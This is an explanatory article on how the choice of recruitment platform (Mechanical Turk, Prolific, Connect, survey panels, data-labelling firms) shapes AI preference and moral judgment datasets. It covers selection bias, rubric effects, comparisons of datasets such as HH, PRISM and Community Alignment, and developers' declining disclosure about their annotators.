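# How the choice of crowdsourcing platform shapes preference and moral judgment datasets

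## What recruitment platforms are and how they enter a dataset

A preference dataset records people's choices between AI outputs, or their ratings of them, which developers use to train and evaluate models. Respondents might see a user's question, such as "My father wants to stop taking his blood-pressure pills, what do I tell him?", with two chatbot replies, and choose the better one. A moral judgment dataset records people's verdicts on whether acts, policies or treatments are right, wrong, fair or permissible. Respondents might read that a nurse looked up a neighbour's medical record out of curiosity and told nobody, then judge whether this was wrong. Dataset builders mostly get their respondents from a recruitment platform, meaning any service that finds and pays them, such as a crowdsourcing site, a survey panel or a data-labelling company.

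Suppose, using invented figures, that 71% of Canadian respondents in one dataset call the act in the nurse question wrong, compared with 58% of Kenyan respondents in another. The 13-point gap could come from the platforms as well as the countries, because the Canadians were recruited through Prolific, a company with a vetted pool of research participants, and the Kenyans through a local survey panel whose members signed up for rewards. This situation is common because Prolific does not support every country. It puts applicants from unsupported countries on a waitlist, and gives as its example a country outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. A researcher who wants data from both countries may therefore need two suppliers.

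### The kinds of source

Amazon Mechanical Turk was the best-known open task market. "Requesters" posted small paid jobs, workers picked the ones they wanted, and Amazon ran the accounts and payments. Kauffman (2026), who worked there full-time, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that the site launched in late 2005 and once had more than 500,000 workers signed up. In a testimonial that Amazon displayed, the Allen Institute for AI described using Mechanical Turk to build datasets that teach models common sense. Amazon shut the site permanently on 30 September 2026 (Amazon, *Closure FAQs*, 2026), so studies run there can no longer be repeated on the same platform, though the data remain in use.

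Prolific and CloudResearch Connect are managed research pools. Participants still choose among posted studies, but the company decides who may join, monitors participants and removes some. A methods section that says only "we recruited through CloudResearch" is ambiguous, because the firm has also offered a toolkit for recruiting Mechanical Turk workers. Connect is a separate pool, and CloudResearch states that the overwhelming majority of Connect participants have no Mechanical Turk account.

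A survey panel is a standing list of people who have agreed to answer questionnaires. Some panels take anyone who responds to an advertisement or a rewards site, while others admit only people the company has invited at random. Data-labelling companies hire staff or contractors, train them on a client's written guidelines and assign them the work, so the client may never deal with the labellers. Unpaid volunteers are visitors to a public website who answer because the subject interests them or a friend sent them the link.

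| Kind of source | Who decides entry | Who screens the answers | Who sets the pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open task market (Mechanical Turk) | Amazon, after an identity check | The requester | The requester |
| Managed research pool (Prolific, Connect) | The platform, which may refuse applicants | Platform and researcher | The researcher, on Prolific above a fixed minimum |
| Opt-in survey panel | Mostly the respondents, who enrol themselves | Mostly the panel company | The panel company |
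| Probability survey panel (KnowledgePanel) | A random draw, then the person invited | The panel company | The panel company |
| Data-labelling company | The company | The company, against the client's guidelines | The company |
| Volunteer website | Whoever visits | The dataset's builders | Nobody pays |

### One judgment, from sign-up to label

Before someone's verdict on the nurse can enter a published file, that person needs an account on a recruitment platform. According to Amazon's *FAQs* from before the closure, a would-be Mechanical Turk worker gave a country of residence and tax details and usually passed an automated identity check within minutes. Amazon asked for a government document only if that check failed.

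Prolific is much harder to enter. According to the company's *Methodological Justification Pack*, it invites 13% of waitlist applicants and 55% of those pass onboarding, so about 7 in 100 get in. Onboarding matches a live video selfie to a government document and screens for speeding, low effort and misuse of AI. Some of the other 93 are still on the waitlist, because Prolific invites people according to the demographics and expertise researchers currently want. Connect applicants upload an ID, take a short verification survey and wait up to 30 days for a decision. CloudResearch's *Welcome to Connect!* tells them that the decision is final and comes without reasons.

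These entry checks could shift the moral views that a dataset records, even though none of them tests for moral views. If people who distrust institutions are less willing to film their faces for a company, a pool that requires a video check will include fewer of them, and every dataset drawn from that pool will lack the answers of those who stayed away.

Next, the person has to pick the task. Mechanical Turk workers chose from a list of jobs they qualified for, and Connect participants also choose from what researchers post, so the title and posted reward help determine who takes part. Mechanical Turk requesters could also restrict a task to workers with "Masters" status. Amazon granted this status using a statistical model that considered approval rates, length of service and variety of work, and workers could not apply for it.

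Panels instead send invitations, which leaves members less choice of surveys, but still some. The research firm Ipsos runs KnowledgePanel, an American panel with about 61,000 active members. Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel 2025 Year in Review* (2026) reports that members were assigned an average of 2.5 surveys a month and completed 1.6. For surveys open at least five days, the completion rate averaged 65% overall, 75% among members aged 60 and over, and 46% among Spanish-language members.

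When answering, the respondent may read the item carefully, skim it, or click at random. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on annotation work and reports that workers tend to regard requesters as better informed than themselves, so they try to judge ambiguous items from the requester's standpoint. That may be harmless for labelling street signs, but for the nurse question it means the dataset records a guess about what a researcher thinks instead of the respondent's own judgment.

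The answer may also not be the respondent's own. In an AI-assisted response, a person submits an answer that an AI tool supplied in whole or in part. In an AI-agent response, software completes the task without a person answering. Prolific sensibly treats these as separate threats, because a video selfie hinders unattended software but doesn't stop a verified person from pasting in a chatbot's answer.

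Quality filtering comes after submission. Amazon's rules let a requester reject work they believed was wrong, which makes sense for a transcribed receipt but little sense for a moral judgment. However, Amazon's developer guide, *Approving and rejecting work*, advised rejecting work only when a worker had clearly made no effort. If the requester did nothing for 30 days, Amazon approved the work automatically. Connect does the same after 14 days, and CloudResearch's *Data Integrity and Security on Connect* describes an extra option to reject an answer but still pay for it.

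A filter also changes who is in the sample. On Prolific, a researcher may ask someone who has failed a fair comprehension check twice to return the submission, and another participant then takes the place. Rejections can also limit which studies people can join later. Prolific removes participants who have too many rejections, Connect participants with many rejections have fewer studies open to them, and Mechanical Turk requesters could block workers whose assignments they had consistently rejected. Amazon wrote in its developer guide that most workers "zealously guard their approval rating". A worker who suspects that an odd answer will look careless therefore has some reason to give an ordinary one.

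Respondents receive payment last, but they usually know the amount beforehand, so it also influences which tasks they choose. Mechanical Turk requesters set their own rewards, while Prolific enforces a minimum of $8 an hour.

The dataset's builders then turn answers into a label, and this step can enlarge a difference that the platform introduced. Suppose 55% of one pool and 45% of another would call the nurse's act wrong, and the builders publish the majority verdict of five respondents. The label will be "wrong" about 59% of the time with the first pool and about 41% with the second, so a 10-point gap between the pools becomes a gap of nearly 19 points between their labels. A reader of the finished file may be unable to tell that this happened. Díaz and colleagues found that dataset builders often treat annotators as interchangeable, choosing them on quality metrics and documenting little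 about who they are.

### Opt-in, quota and probability samples

Mechanical Turk, Prolific and Connect all provide opt-in samples. Respondents sign themselves up, so each person's chance of being included is unknown, except that it is zero for people who never go online.

A quota sample is an opt-in sample in which the researcher fixes the share of respondents with certain traits, such as age and sex, to match the census, and recruits until each quota is full. Cornesse and Maslovskaya (2023), in *Nonprobability Online Samples*, give the example that if 10% of the population is unemployed, 10% of the sample should be too. The sample will then match the population on unemployment, but researchers can only assume that it matches on anything else. As they explain, the estimate will be accurate if the quota traits strongly predict the answer in question. Age and sex might predict views on pensions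 rather well, but it is far from obvious that they predict verdicts on the nurse. Samples that platforms advertise as "representative" are usually quota samples, so they may not match the population on traits without quotas.

For a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a list that covers the population, with known chances of selection. Ipsos recruits for its KnowledgePanel by drawing home addresses, and nobody can enrol without an invitation. People still select themselves into such panels after the random draw, by choosing whether to take part. Ipsos sampled 635,000 households in 2025 and profiled 20,354 new members, roughly 3 for every 100 households. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has a similar panel. In August 2025, 93% of the members it sampled for one survey answered. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology*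 (2025) gives a cumulative response rate of 3%, which also accounts for refusals at recruitment and later dropouts.

Selecting participants at random still seems to make samples considerably more accurate. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* compared three probability panels and three opt-in samples from 2021 with 28 benchmarks, mostly from government surveys and records. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples, which overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points. Pew has a stake in the result because it owns a probability panel, but Cornesse and Maslovskaya count 37 studies, of which 23 found probability samples more accurate.

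All three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, apparently because civically engaged people are more likely to join. Civic engagement may also correlate with moral views, so the panels could misrepresent those too. Pew could measure error only because official figures exist for food stamps and votes. No such figures exist for moral judgments, such as the share of Kenyans who think the nurse did wrong.

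### An accounting identity for an observed gap

Back to the 13 points. They are the sum of five parts:

observed gap = population difference + difference in who was selected + difference in how they answered + difference in AI-supplied content + difference in questions and date

To see why this must hold, start in one country with the share of all adults who would call the act wrong if each of them answered attentively, truthfully and unaided, to a fixed wording on a fixed date. Call it P. Now restrict the count to the people whom the platform actually delivered, still answering under those ideal conditions, and call the share S. Let them answer with the care and candour they really brought, and the share becomes R. Add whatever AI tools supplied, including entries with no person behind them, and it becomes A. Finally use the wording and date that the dataset's builders really used, which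 gives the recorded figure, D. Then

D = P + (S − P) + (R − S) + (A − R) + (D − A)

because everything on the right cancels except D. Write the same line for the other country, subtract, and the five differences are the five terms of the identity. It is true by arithmetic and assumes nothing about how people behave. (The size of a term can depend on the order of the steps, since the people a platform over-recruits may also be the ones who click carelessly. The total does not change.)

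The terms follow total survey error, the standard framework in survey research, as presented by Cornesse and Maslovskaya. It separates errors of representation (who is in the sample) from errors of measurement (what their answers capture). The selection term belongs to representation. It also includes random sampling error, which is all that a margin of error covers. In Pew's August 2025 survey of 5,153 people, that margin was plus or minus 1.6 points. The answering and AI terms both belong to measurement, but they are separate because their remedies differ.

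A platform effect is the difference in recorded answers caused by recruiting through one platform rather than another, with target population, questions and date held fixed. It works through the selection, answering and AI terms but need not account for all of them. For example, people in one country might avoid the ends of a rating scale whichever platform recruits them. That tendency would be part of the answering term but not a platform effect.

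Three different accounts fit the two published percentages exactly. In the first, Canadians and Kenyans really do differ by 13 points and the other terms are zero. In the second, the true figure is 71% in both countries and the Canadian dataset is perfect, but the Kenyan panel over-recruited people who are lenient about privacy, which lowers its figure to 65%. A fifth of them clicked at random between "wrong" and "not wrong", which lowers it to 62%. AI-supplied answers and a looser translation each take off 2 more points, leaving 58%. In the third, the populations differ by 20 points and the panel's selection hides 7 of them.

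One comparison of two datasets gives one equation with five unknowns. Adding respondents from the same two platforms would shrink only the chance part of the selection term. Repeating the comparison with the same pairing of country and platform would most likely give 13 points again, whichever of the three accounts is correct.

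## Where existing preference and moral datasets found their people

The datasets used to train and test models mostly share the flaw in the Canadian and Kenyan figures. Each has its own recruitment method, collection period and instructions, so any comparison between two of them involves many differences at once.

### Who answered

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of the public documentation for six families of language models, describes how Anthropic recruited workers for its 2022 helpful-and-harmless (HH) dataset. Anthropic mainly hired American Mechanical Turk workers with Masters status, picked the most prolific, and later added freelancers from Upwork, a marketplace for contract work. It did not filter workers by how often they agreed with each other or by any other direct measure of label quality. The workers chatted with a model and chose the better of two replies at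 each turn. In a separate project on harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad replies and chose the more harmful one.

Hiring the most prolific workers means that a few people produce much of a dataset. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that 115 people made HH's 169,352 comparisons, and that 28 of them supplied most of the annotations. Those 28 made more than 3,000 choices each, on average. In 2023, Meta used HH, among other public data, to train the reward model for Llama 2, which scores replies the way the labellers would have.

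Researchers still use HH despite its age. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) trained models on HH and two newer datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. They treated HH as a control case with relatively uniform preferences because it has no demographic annotations. Without those annotations, though, nobody can tell whether different groups agreed.

Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific in late 2023 for PRISM (2024), which links every answer to the person who gave it and their background. Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues collected at Meta, has 3,603 people in five countries. Meta hired them through a data-labelling company not named in the paper.

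For the smaller *PluriHarms* dataset, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans on Prolific to rate how harmful it would be for an AI to answer each of 150 requests. All 202 people who took a short literacy test passed it. The first 108 to sign up got places in the main study, and filling places in this order favours people who check the site often. The team then dropped 8 people who failed attention checks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, later reanalysed both PRISM and PluriHarms and found systematic inconsistency in people's ratings.

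The table adds a moral judgment dataset from 2026, MoralAltDataset.

| Dataset | Recruitment source | People, place and pay | Date | What people had to do | What is public about individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | Mechanical Turk, later Upwork | 115 in the US | By early 2022 | Choose the more helpful reply, or the more harmful one | No individual identifiers or demographics in the data |
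| PRISM | Prolific | 1,500 from 75 countries | Late 2023 | Talk to several models and judge their replies | Individual answers and demographics |
| Community Alignment | Data-labelling company | 3,603 in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, at $28–90 an hour | April–May and September–October 2025 | Choose among four replies by personal opinion | Individual answers and demographics |
| PluriHarms | Prolific | 100 in the US, at $15 an hour | Published January 2026 | Rate harm from 0 to 100 by personal values | Individual ratings, demographics and psychological measures |
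| MoralAltDataset | The research team's own supervised sessions | 31 people of 13 nationalities, at about $14.58 an hour | Published 2026 | Choose the most appropriate way out of a dilemma | Group totals for demographics; a majority verdict per dilemma |

The best-known moral datasets are older and found their participants in different ways. For ETHICS, published in 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues used Mechanical Turk workers and discarded scenarios on which the workers disagreed too much. This is a reasonable way to remove badly written scenarios, but it also removes those on which two platforms or countries would be most likely to differ. Delphi, a model that produces moral judgments of everyday acts, was trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which Jiang and colleagues compiled in 2021 from several earlier datasets, including ETHICS. The bank therefore has no single recruitment source. The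 Moral Machine, which Awad and colleagues reported on in 2018, was a public website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Unpaid volunteers from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions there. All three datasets are now dated as records of what people think, although researchers have continued to use the Moral Machine's dilemmas to test language models.

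MoralAltDataset, from *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), goes to the other extreme. Its participants worked either under direct supervision or with their screens shared, so that nobody could consult a chatbot. This deals with AI-assisted responses better than any platform in the table does, but it left the dataset with a tiny and unusual sample. All 31 participants were aged 19 to 34; 24 were women and 10 were Korean.

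In the same study, one group chose between two courses of action in each dilemma, while a separate group saw the same two along with a compromise and a "reframed" option. The second group's majority verdict was one of the added options about 61% of the time. Two datasets that offer different options could easily show a gap much bigger than 13 points, even if the same people answered both.

### Own opinion or a rubric

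People who label "preferences" may be saying which reply they like or applying someone else's rubric, a written standard for what counts as a good reply. The published file often looks the same in both cases, with one reply marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

Community Alignment asked people for their opinions and told them, "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value". This was a sensible precaution, since Díaz and colleagues found that workers tend to judge from the requester's standpoint. Zhang and colleagues remark that "preference" collection often involves an external rubric. PluriHarms also asked people to use their own values, though it fixed the ends of the scale with example questions, one about the weather in Seattle for 0 and one about trafficking children for 100.

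Data collection for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT, was much closer to applying a rubric. According to Chalkidis, OpenAI hired 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and screened applicants partly on whether they agreed with its researchers about sensitive content and about which replies were better. It told them to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The contractors' own values presumably didn't change between the two stages. OpenAI acknowledged in its paper that the model was aligned to the preferences of a specific group of people, including its researchers, and not to "human values" in general.

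HH is in between. Anthropic explained helpfulness and harmlessness to the workers and gave examples, but mostly let them interpret the words as they saw fit.

To see what a rubric does to a comparison, take the question about the father who wants to stop his blood-pressure pills. Reply A says that the decision is his and suggests asking what worries him. Reply B says to call his doctor today. Let *a* be the share of a population who personally prefer A. Suppose the rubric requires B, and that a share *f* of respondents follow it while the rest answer for themselves. If following the rubric has nothing to do with which reply a person likes, then

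recorded share choosing A = (1 − *f*) × *a*

Suppose *a* is 70% in one country and 40% in another. If 90% of respondents in both follow the rubric, the recorded shares are 7% and 4%, so a real difference of 30 points shrinks to 3. Now suppose *a* is 60% in both countries, but 90% of a labelling company's trained staff follow the rubric in one, while only 50% of a survey panel do in the other. The recorded shares are then 6% and 30%, a 24-point gap that comes entirely from the platforms.

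Telling annotators to give their own opinion doesn't entirely remove the problem. In the main phase of Community Alignment, annotators had to justify 28% of their choices in writing. Auditors graded samples of these explanations, not the preferences themselves, and the team removed people whose explanations were repeatedly poor. Without some such check, little would stop people from clicking at random. Still, someone who prefers a reply for its religious warmth might find "it was more concise" easier to defend to an auditor, and might start choosing the more concise replies. I know of no test of whether that happened.

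### PRISM against Community Alignment

PRISM and Community Alignment were both designed to capture varied values, and both identify individual respondents. Community Alignment also borrowed PRISM's wording when it asked people to talk to the model about something that mattered to them or represented their values. These similarities could lead a researcher to combine the datasets and conclude, for example, that Indians in one want something different from Britons in the other.

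The shared wording covers only part of either dataset. PRISM also had conversations on controversial topics and conversations with no guidance, while Community Alignment began with prompts that its builders had written. Here is what else changes along with the platform:

| Factor | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Late 2023 | Two waves in 2025 |
| Countries | 75, with demographically balanced samples for the US and UK only | Five, with a balanced subset for each |
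| Target population | The general public, in the balanced samples | Users of generative AI |
| Language | 1% of comparisons not in English | 66% not in English |
| Pay | Set by the researchers, above Prolific's minimum | Set by the labelling company, by country and education |
| Prompts | Written by respondents | Partly preset, partly written by respondents |
| Source of replies | 21 models, sampled independently | One model, mostly told to write replies with differing values |
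| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Written reasons | Generally once, after a conversation | For 44% of individual choices |

Community Alignment also gave every annotator ten training tasks and removed more than 350 people who failed several quality or performance checks. Its annotators therefore had more practice and correction before most of their answers counted.

A gap between annotators and the general population isn't a platform effect if it comes from the study's choice of target population. Zhang and colleagues wanted their annotators to resemble the people who use generative AI in each country, so even perfect recruitment would not have produced a representative sample of all adults. Recruitment was also far from perfect. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. Annotators over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software, and all annotators had to know some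 English, even those who judged replies in Hindi or Portuguese. The balanced subsets correct for age, gender and ethnicity but not education. About 77% of the American annotators had completed at least a post-secondary course, both in the full sample and in the balanced subset.

The replies people are shown probably matter at least as much as any of this, since people can only choose from what they see. Zhang and colleagues classified replies along two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. When they sampled four replies independently from a model, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time, averaged across models. Asking the model for replies with diverse values raised this to 60%.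 For survival values, the figure rose from 30% to 53%.

A devout respondent in PRISM might never have been offered a devout reply to choose, while the same person in Community Alignment often would have been. Comparing the two datasets would therefore make it look as though Community Alignment's platform had recruited more religious people.

An experiment in the same paper isolates this effect by taking the humans out. Zhang and colleagues kept PRISM's prompts and had an AI judge choose whichever reply best fitted a given value, such as traditionalism. They then trained models on the judge's choices, using either PRISM's original replies or a new set that they had asked a model to make diverse. With the original replies, the trained models mostly moved only a little towards the chosen value. With the diverse replies, fine-tuned models typically beat their untrained versions in 70 to 90% of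 comparisons. The judge's taste was the same throughout, so the difference came from the menu. (The judge was itself imperfect, agreeing with hand labels 86% of the time on one dimension and 78% on the other, but it had the same flaws in both conditions.)

A researcher could limit the comparison to Americans who wrote in English about their own values, and to the first turn of each conversation. This would hold country and language fixed and make the wording nearly the same, but platform, date, pay, training and the source of the replies would still differ. The comparison also could no longer be used to learn about other countries, which is why most people would want it.

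Variation within countries is another reason to be wary of country comparisons here. Before building the dataset, Zhang and colleagues had the polling firm YouGov survey 15,000 people in the same five countries, matching each national sample on age, gender, education and region. Respondents chose among replies to everyday prompts such as requests for travel advice. The two value dimensions accounted for little of the variation between countries, while people within each country differed a great deal. If that also holds for Community Alignment, hiring a somewhat different group of Indians could shift the Indian average by more than the gap between India and Italy.

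### What developers stopped publishing

The information above is available only because these datasets came with descriptions. Outsiders now have almost no such descriptions of the private data behind the major commercial models. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, write that after 2022 major models "virtually stopped reporting on annotator backgrounds or training practices". Their source is Chalkidis, who checked the documentation of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen for answers to the same ten questions. One question was how the developer hired, selected and prepared its annotators.

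Reporting on annotators' backgrounds ended with 2022, and reporting on how they were screened lasted about a year longer. The InstructGPT and HH papers, both from 2022, gave annotators' demographics and described how they were hired. Meta's Llama 2 paper, from July 2023, still described tests of grammar, reading, writing and the handling of sensitive topics, but gave neither the number of annotators nor their backgrounds. Chalkidis adds that these tests may not have applied to the people who supplied preferences.

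Companies have since published very little about their annotators. Chalkidis found no further information in OpenAI's documents from GPT-4 onwards, and none at all in those for Gemma and Qwen. In the Gemini report, Google says it considers demographic diversity for "certain" data projects, but doesn't say whether preference collection is one of them. Anthropic says in its documents for Claude 3 and 4 that it works with several data work platforms, which engage and manage the workers. Chalkidis's survey ends with GPT-5 in August 2025 and covers only what companies published, so it can't show what they record internally.

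*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) covers 14 developers and 100 indicators of openness. The developers reported on themselves and disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, but labour was among the areas where most or all of them remained opaque.

Academic papers, by contrast, now report more of the basics. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) examines reports of human annotation in language-processing research. The share that omitted the total number of annotators fell from 50.5% in 2018–2021 to 31.6% in 2022–2025, and the share that omitted how they were recruited fell from 13.1% to 8.3%. Three quarters of the recent reports still omit how many items each annotator handled, so readers usually couldn't discover a group like HH's 28.

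Commercial developers' silence may well matter less than it used to, because they now rely heavily on AI-generated feedback. Meta's Llama 3 paper, for instance, says that most of its training data is model-generated. But people still choose among outputs for some of these companies, as Anthropic's own documents confirm, and without documentation outsiders can't tell how much those choices count.

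Even a short description of a model's labellers can prevent mistaken assumptions about them. Of InstructGPT's labellers, 53% were in Southeast Asia, 17% were in the United States, and about 90% had a degree. A reader who knew only that an American company had built the model might have attributed its habits to American values, wrongly assuming that most of the labellers lived in the United States. An outsider who notices that a current commercial model is unusually cautious about, say, family disputes can't check whether the caution came from the labellers' own views, a rubric, or a platform that removed people who disagreed with it. Nor can they tell whether a change between two versions of the model followed a change of supplier.

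## Who joins each platform

An outsider who knew which company supplied a model's labellers would still need to know what sort of people join that company's pool. The selection term in the accounting identity for the 13-point gap between Canada and Kenya represents who joins the pool.

### From hearing of a platform to choosing a study

To contribute to a dataset, a person must hear of the platform, apply to join, pass the entry checks, stay active and choose the study. At each stage, some kinds of people drop out more than others.

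Opt-in panels recruit people through advertisements on social media and search engines, or through websites that offer rewards for answering surveys. People who block advertisements may never hear of a panel. Slides from the National Academies (2024) show how people enter a panel through banner ads, mobile apps and affiliate networks, and how one panel supplies many separate samples.

Prolific's entry checks let through about 7 in 100 people on its waitlist. CloudResearch says it uses technical checks on Connect to verify that each participant uses one account, is in the United States and doesn't send several responses from one internet address. The address rule is meant to stop people answering twice, but it might also keep out a student whose flatmate has just finished the same survey.

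After joining, members get bored, find better-paid work or lose their accounts. A panel can also drop people on purpose. Pew Research Center, for example, has begun retiring members of groups that are overrepresented in its American Trends Panel.

Figures for the final stage, from invitation to starting a survey, are rare. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) invited 6,032 Prolific members who lived in Germany, spoke fluent German and had a 95% acceptance rate on earlier tasks. About 21% of them (1,260) started the survey. It closed once it had filled 1,200 places, so many of the other 79% may have seen it too late rather than refused.

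On survey panels, software helps determine which surveys a member takes. Jerit and Barabas (2023) describe "routers" that match willing members to surveys they will probably qualify for, while the company tries to fill its quotas. A member might therefore end up in a moral judgment survey because another survey was already full.

Small differences at each stage multiply. If people who are relaxed about privacy are 20% more likely than privacy-minded people to get through each of the five stages, they are about two and a half times (1.2⁵) as likely to appear in the dataset.

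### How selection shifts an average

Let *p* be a person's chance of taking part, with all five stages combined, and let *y* be that person's answer, counted as 1 for approving of an act and 0 for disapproving. The true figure is E(*y*), the average over the population. In a large sample without weighting, people turn up in proportion to *p*, so the recorded average is E(*py*) / E(*p*). Subtracting the true figure gives the bias:

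bias = E(*py*) / E(*p*) − E(*y*) = Cov(*p*, *y*) / E(*p*)

The covariance Cov(*p*, *y*) equals E(*py*) − E(*p*)E(*y*). It is positive if people who are more likely to take part are also more likely to approve, negative if they are less likely to approve, and zero if taking part and approving are unrelated.

Suppose half of a population approves of an act at a rate of 30% and the other half at 60%, so the true figure is 45%. The second half joins twice as often, with a 2% chance of taking part against 1%. Then

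E(*p*) = ½ × 0.01 + ½ × 0.02 = 0.015

E(*py*) = ½ × 0.01 × 0.30 + ½ × 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.0075

and the sample shows 0.0075 / 0.015 = 50%. The formula gives the same answer: the covariance is 0.0075 − 0.015 × 0.45 = 0.00075, and dividing by 0.015 gives a bias of 5 points.

Only the ratio between the two chances of joining matters, so chances of 20% and 10% would produce the same 5-point error. Recruiting ten times as many people wouldn't reduce the error; it would only make the sample's result more reliably close to 50%. The sample would show 52.5% if the second half joined three times as often as the first, and about 57% if it joined ten times as often.

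The bias also depends on the question. If 45% of each half approved of some other act, the same lopsided sample would get that figure right. *Who are the online panelists* (2025) similarly concedes that even convincing theoretical objections to opt-in panels can't rule out that a particular survey on a particular panel comes very close to a good probability survey. For the same reason, a platform that does well on questions about smoking or employment may not do well on questions about right and wrong.

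Suppose two platforms lean in opposite directions. Half of the population is relaxed about privacy and approves of the nurse's act at a rate of 60%, while the other half is privacy-minded and approves at 30%. One platform requires applicants to film their faces, and relaxed people are 2.5 times as likely as privacy-minded people to end up in its samples. The other requires only an email address, and privacy-minded people are 2.5 times as likely to end up in its samples. The first platform would record 51% approval and the second 39%. A 20% difference at each of five stages, which compounds to a factor of about 2.5, would therefore produce nearly all of the 13-point gap within a single population.

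### Choosing a study by its topic

People don't know what questions they will be asked when they sign up to a platform, but they often have some idea when they pick a study, so *p* and *y* are most likely to be correlated at that stage.

*A population based investigation of participation rate and self selection bias* first surveyed people and then invited them into an experiment on daily feelings. People were more likely to agree if they thought the topic was important, said they were interested in research on daily feelings, or had higher incomes, better computer skills or a more "open" personality. Workload also affected participation. Everyone assigned to a one-time survey agreed to take part, compared with two thirds of those assigned to record their feelings repeatedly.

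Interest in the topic probably still matters when the topic is euthanasia, even though moral judgments are very different from daily feelings. The finding on workload also suggests that a dataset built from long chatbot conversations, such as PRISM, may lose more people at this stage than a two-minute survey would.

A study's topic can bias its results by influencing who takes part. Bienzeisler, Barel-Ben David and Keller, in *Sampling in science communication survey research*, point out that people probably need some trust in science to fill in a scientist's questionnaire about it. They reviewed 404 survey studies in science communication and found that researchers relied heavily on non-probability samples, often from panels. A survey that recruits this way will tend to overestimate trust in scientists. By the same reasoning, a study advertised as "Rate the answers of an AI chatbot" may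 attract people who like chatbots, along with a few who strongly dislike them.

A vaguer task title, such as "Give your opinion on some everyday situations", would make participation depend less on how people feel about the topic, but someone who dislikes it can still quit after the second question. Unlike people who never click on the task, those who quit leave the researcher an unfinished response.

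### One questionnaire on nine samples

*Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* (Stagnaro, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) compares platforms using responses from 13,053 people who were given the same questionnaire between June 2022 and November 2023.

Two of the samples came from Prolific and two from Connect, one of each pair with demographic quotas and one without. One came from Lucid, a marketplace that draws respondents from many panels, and one from a panel called Forthright. The "Open MTurk" sample came from Mechanical Turk with no filters, the "CR Toolkit" sample was recruited there with CloudResearch's tools, and the ninth sample was labeled CRSTAL. The team kept each platform's standard quotas and payments. This makes the results practical, because researchers normally buy the service in this form, but it mixes differences in pay with differences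 in membership.

The questionnaire asked about demographics and political attitudes, and included seven attention checks, a task that took effort and a question about honesty. Stagnaro and colleagues built an index of response validity from attention, effort, honesty, speeding and dropping out. They also asked how often people took surveys and recorded which device each person used.

To measure representativeness, the team compared each sample with the 2020 American National Election Study (ANES), a long-running academic survey based on a probability sample. They added up the absolute deviations:

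distance = |s₁ − b₁| + |s₂ − b₂| + …

where each s is a sample's figure and each b the benchmark's. With invented numbers, suppose the benchmark has 35% graduates and 50% in favour of stricter gun laws. A sample with 50% graduates and 60% in favour is at a distance of 15 + 10 = 25 points. Errors in opposite directions can't cancel. The team calculated distances for the whole sample and also separately by party.

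| Samples | Response validity | Match with the ANES | Answering on a phone or other mobile device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific and Connect (with and without quotas), CRSTAL | High | Weaker | Under 10% |
| CR Toolkit | Middle | Weaker | Under 10% |
| Forthright | Middle | Among the two closest | About 70% |
| Lucid | Low | Among the two closest | About 70% |
| Open MTurk | Low | Weaker | Under 10% |

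Lucid and Forthright came closest to the ANES on attitudes as well as demographics, even though they had no quotas on attitudes. Their respondents also answered less carefully, which Stagnaro and colleagues treat as part of a general trade-off between representativeness and validity. A researcher who wants to know what Americans think therefore has to choose between a fairly typical sample and a more attentive one.

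Quotas themselves probably don't cause the carelessness. Prolific and Connect stayed in the top tier with and without them, though the tiers are broad enough to hide a modest decline. Phone use is a more likely cause, and Stagnaro and colleagues suggest it as the mechanism. Someone answering on a phone may be distracted, for example while standing in a queue. But the study didn't assign phones and laptops at random, so people who answer on phones may be less attentive for other reasons. Banning phones would also exclude people who own no other device.

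Frequent survey-takers were concentrated in the less representative samples, and their answers scored higher on validity. People who take surveys at a desk every day are unlike the general population, and the practice probably makes them good at answering surveys.

Removing people who failed two attention checks at the start of the survey raised average validity from 0.771 to 0.822, with the largest gains in the worst samples, without appreciably reducing representativeness. Harsher filtering was riskier, and Lucid was the most sensitive to it. Dataset builders can therefore improve validity with little loss of representativeness by recruiting a broad sample with quotas and filtering only on two early attention checks.

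#### Averages survive better than group differences

Stagnaro and colleagues also repeated two well-known experiments on every sample. In one, Americans reliably support spending on "the poor" more than spending on "welfare". In the other, the amount of risk people accept depends on whether the same policy against a disease is described by the lives it saves or the lives it loses. Both effects appeared in all nine samples. Coppock and McClellan (2019) had earlier run replications on Lucid that came close to the original results, but they warned that this did not guarantee future experiments would replicate there too.

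In the welfare experiment, however, the size of the effect varied by party, race and age only in the more representative samples. Weighting recovered the average effect even on open Mechanical Turk, but not these differences between groups.

The choice of platform is a particular problem for research on values. A psychologist testing whether a question's wording matters can use almost any of these samples, but one comparing how Black and white Americans, or Democrats and Republicans, react to the same moral question might find no difference on one platform and a clear difference on another. Many preference and moral judgment datasets exist to allow such comparisons.

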